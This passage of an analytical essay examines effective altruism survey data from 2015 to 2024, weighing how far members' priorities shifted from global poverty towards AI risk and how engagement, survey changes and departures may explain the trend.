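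Two of the four shifts, AI risk's move into the top two ratings and poverty's move out of first place, are clearly more than chance, even allowing for the number of causes one could have tested. The net loss of 8 for poverty, which Hurford and Barnett present as waning interest, could easily be noise. AI risk's gain in first place could also be noise, though less easily.

Of the 35 people who stopped calling poverty the top priority, more than half (at least 18) still rated it near-top, because only 17 people in the whole group dropped it below near-top. Hurford and Barnett also write that more people changed their minds on AI than on poverty. That is true for the top two ratings (43 people against 26) but not for first place, where 46 changed their answer on poverty and 37 on AI.

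Among these 184 people, support for AI risk at the "top or near-top" level rose by about 16 percentage points. They made up fewer than one in twelve of the 2015 respondents and were not typical, since they had stayed in touch with the movement, answered again and used the same email address. Many other returning respondents had taken the short form, which did not record their views on causes. The study is good evidence that some committed members changed their minds, but it doesn't show how far the movement as a whole shifted.

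### Do people arrive for poverty and move to AI?

Hurford and Barnett were testing whether people come to effective altruism to fight poverty, then take up less familiar causes such as AI risk as they learn more. Members often gave this account of themselves. As an example, Hurford and Barnett cite Plant's July 2017 forum post, *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*.

Michael Plant complained that the movement advertised itself as being about effective poverty relief, while many of its members thought the far future, AI safety or animals mattered more. Plant saw two possible reasons. Many members had been inspired by Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, and the movement may have kept that emphasis in its publicity after their views changed. Or members may have thought that poverty was easier to promote than "comparatively weird stuff like AI and animal suffering".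 Plant feared that people who joined because of the poverty message would feel misled if they later found that the person who recruited them thought other causes mattered more. Plant wanted the movement's outreach organisations to set out which problems matter most on a range of moral views, without endorsing any of those views.

A commenter replied that poverty had come first in the 2014 and 2015 surveys and in the then-unpublished 2017 survey, so the publicity might describe the members fairly well even if their leaders thought differently. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of misrepresentation, but it doesn't address the claim about conversion, since poverty could come first in every survey while people steadily left it for AI.

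To look for that stream in the larger 2017 sample, Hurford and Barnett compared "veterans", who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with "newcomers", who had learned about it later. About half the veterans rated AI risk as a top or near-top cause, and fewer newcomers did. Newcomers were far more likely to rate poverty that highly, although most veterans did too. The pattern was much the same with any dividing year from 2011 to 2015. The two groups did not clearly differ on animal welfare, and newcomers were somewhat keener on politics.

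If people normally arrived for poverty and drifted away, newcomers would favour it more than veterans in both surveys. They did in 2017, but in 2015 they favoured it less. Hurford and Barnett concede that the 2017 gap may reflect a different intake. People who joined in 2016 and 2017 may have cared more about poverty than those who joined before them, and may go on doing so.

Departures could also produce the gap. Suppose 70 people join for poverty and 30 for AI risk, and within a few years 35 of the first group and 5 of the second leave. AI risk's share would rise from 30% to 42% without anyone changing their mind. There is some sign that this happens. In the 2019 survey, a difference over causes was the second most common reason people gave for why their interest in effective altruism had declined over the previous year. Departures can't produce such a gap among the matched respondents,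 because the study compares each of them only with their own earlier answers.

Rethink Priorities analysed the 2018 survey using regressions, which estimate how one factor is related to an outcome while holding others fixed. Once the regressions included group membership and other factors, the year in which people had first heard of effective altruism mostly stopped predicting support for AI risk. Newer members were less likely to belong to LessWrong or the EA Forum, whose members favoured AI risk. Time in the movement may still have an effect, because people may come to favour AI risk by reading and arguing on those sites. If so, holding membership fixed removes part of that effect.

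In its *EA Survey 2019*, Rethink Priorities asked people directly whether they had changed causes. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Of those who described the change, 57% had started with poverty and 11% with climate change. Among respondents who chose the long-term future when asked to pick one broad cause, 55% had come from another cause, compared with 16% of those who chose poverty.

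These answers rely on memory and leave out everyone who had quit. Many people also started with poverty, so it would supply many of the converts even if people left every cause at the same rate. But the low figure for poverty is hard to explain unless people mainly switched away from it. Together with the data on matched respondents, it is fairly strong evidence that a good number of people moved from poverty towards AI risk and related causes. They were not typical, since 58% had kept the cause they came with. Neither study can separate the influence of the movement from that of the news. Someone who worried more about AI in 2017 than in 2015 may have been persuaded by other members, or by what AI researchers had done in the meantime.

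### From third place to first

In 2018, the survey team replaced "environmentalism" with "climate change" and split the non-AI far future option into biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Poverty again received the most top ratings, with AI risk second. When Rethink Priorities combined AI risk with the three new options, counting each person only once, poverty still led, but by a much smaller margin.

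In 2019 climate change narrowly overtook AI risk for second place. In the same survey, 41% of respondents chose the long-term future when allowed only one broad cause. They included 85% of the people who had rated AI risk a top priority, but also 46% of those who had done so for climate change and 35% of those who had picked cause prioritization, so the 41% measures something broader than support for AI risk. Of the people who had put poverty first, 87% chose it again as their one broad cause.

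Poverty still had the highest average rating in 2020, clearly ahead of AI risk and cause prioritization, which were about level. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) compared how each of roughly 3,000 respondents had rated pairs of causes in late 2022, and found poverty, AI risk and biosecurity about equal. In the survey that opened in December 2024 (results on causes were published a year later), 35% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered rated AI risk a top priority, and 30% rated global health and poverty a top priority. The two causes had almost the same average rating, just below "near-top".

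The share of people who rated each cause top or near-top shows where the change came:

| Wave | Poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 77% | 43–45% |
| 2018 | 65% | between 31% and 48% |
| 2019 | 62% | between 44% and 49% |
| 2024 | about 70% | about 70% |

Support for AI risk rose by about 25 points between 2017 and 2024, with most or all of the gain coming after 2019. Support for fighting poverty fell by only about seven points. But the share of respondents giving poverty the highest rating fell much more, from at least 47% to 30%, while the share giving AI risk that rating rose from about 18% to 35%. The 184 matched respondents had shown a similar but smaller shift between 2015 and 2017, when many stopped ranking poverty first but kept it near the top.

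Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 results, describes priorities as diverging over the years. Up to 2020, ratings rose for most causes, so some of the early rise for AI risk may reflect a greater willingness to give high ratings. That can't explain the rise after 2022, when only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare went up, while those for biosecurity, climate change and several other causes fell.

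Although AI risk ranked first in 2024, many people who call it a top priority would evidently still spend most of the movement's resources on other causes. Respondents that year would on average have given about 35% to longtermist causes, including AI risk, and about 37% to people alive in the near term. In a smaller survey of about 600 members a year earlier, respondents gave 23% to AI risk alone and 30% to global health and development.

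### Different questions and different people

Changes to the survey form may explain some of the movement in these figures, but they don't look large enough to account for AI risk's 25-point gain. The five points on the rating scale kept the same meaning throughout, although Elsey and Moss note slight differences in wording in 2015 and 2017. The other causes on the list changed more. In 2017, respondents who worried about engineered pandemics could only choose the non-AI far future, but from 2018 there was a separate option for that concern. From 2018 people could also answer "not considered / not sure", and the team left those answers out of its percentages. Poverty later became "global health and poverty", which may have won it some support, since a tenth of the people who wrote in their own cause in 2019 had wanted to separate global health from poverty.

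The sample also became more engaged in the effective altruism community. In 2019 the survey introduced a five-level engagement scale, whose highest level describes someone heavily involved in the community, who might help to lead a local group or work at one of the movement's organisations. Elsey and Moss count the top two levels as highly engaged. This group made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, and its members support prioritising AI risk more than less engaged respondents do.

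The growing share of highly engaged respondents explains at most two or three points of the rise in support for longtermist causes. In 2022, 47% of the highly engaged gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 26% of everyone else. With those same percentages but the 2019 mix of engagement, the overall figure would have been about 35% instead of 38%. Elsey and Moss also found that ratings of AI risk rose in both groups between 2019 and 2022. The averages published for 2024 imply that the highly engaged were still a little over half the sample, so a change in engagement can't explain why ratings of AI risk rose after 2022.

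Engagement is a much better guide to who prioritises AI risk at any one time. In 2024 it was the strongest predictor of people's priorities. Highly engaged people would have given 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged people would have given 30% and 46%.

Readers of Elsey and Moss's post suggested explanations for this pattern other than informed members converging on the right answer. One pointed out that the scale gives most weight to direct work within the movement, so someone who earns a salary elsewhere and gives much of it to malaria charities may be just as committed but count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away a tenth of their income also leaned towards longtermist causes. Another reader noted that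 one funder provided 72% of the money for building up the movement and that most of it went to longtermist work. Causes with the most jobs and conferences behind them would plausibly have the most engaged supporters.

The surveys can't show whether people come to favour AI risk because they are involved or get involved because they already favour it. Those who disagree may also drift away. A commenter on the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest, partly because they thought the movement was replacing concrete good with speculation.

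The 2024 survey is still the latest to have reported on causes, so there is no data on members' priorities from 2026, when effective altruism became a political target. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that Trump administration officials attacked the movement that September for promoting AI "doom". Peter Singer responded in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), citing *The Economist* for the claim that most people who know the movement's ideas support it, but that claim is about the public and not about what members prioritise. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, argued that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. The 2024 results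 are compatible with that but can't confirm it, because respondents rated how much priority AI risk should get, not how likely a catastrophe is. About three in ten rated it below near-top priority, and the other seven in ten could have rated it higher while thinking disaster unlikely.
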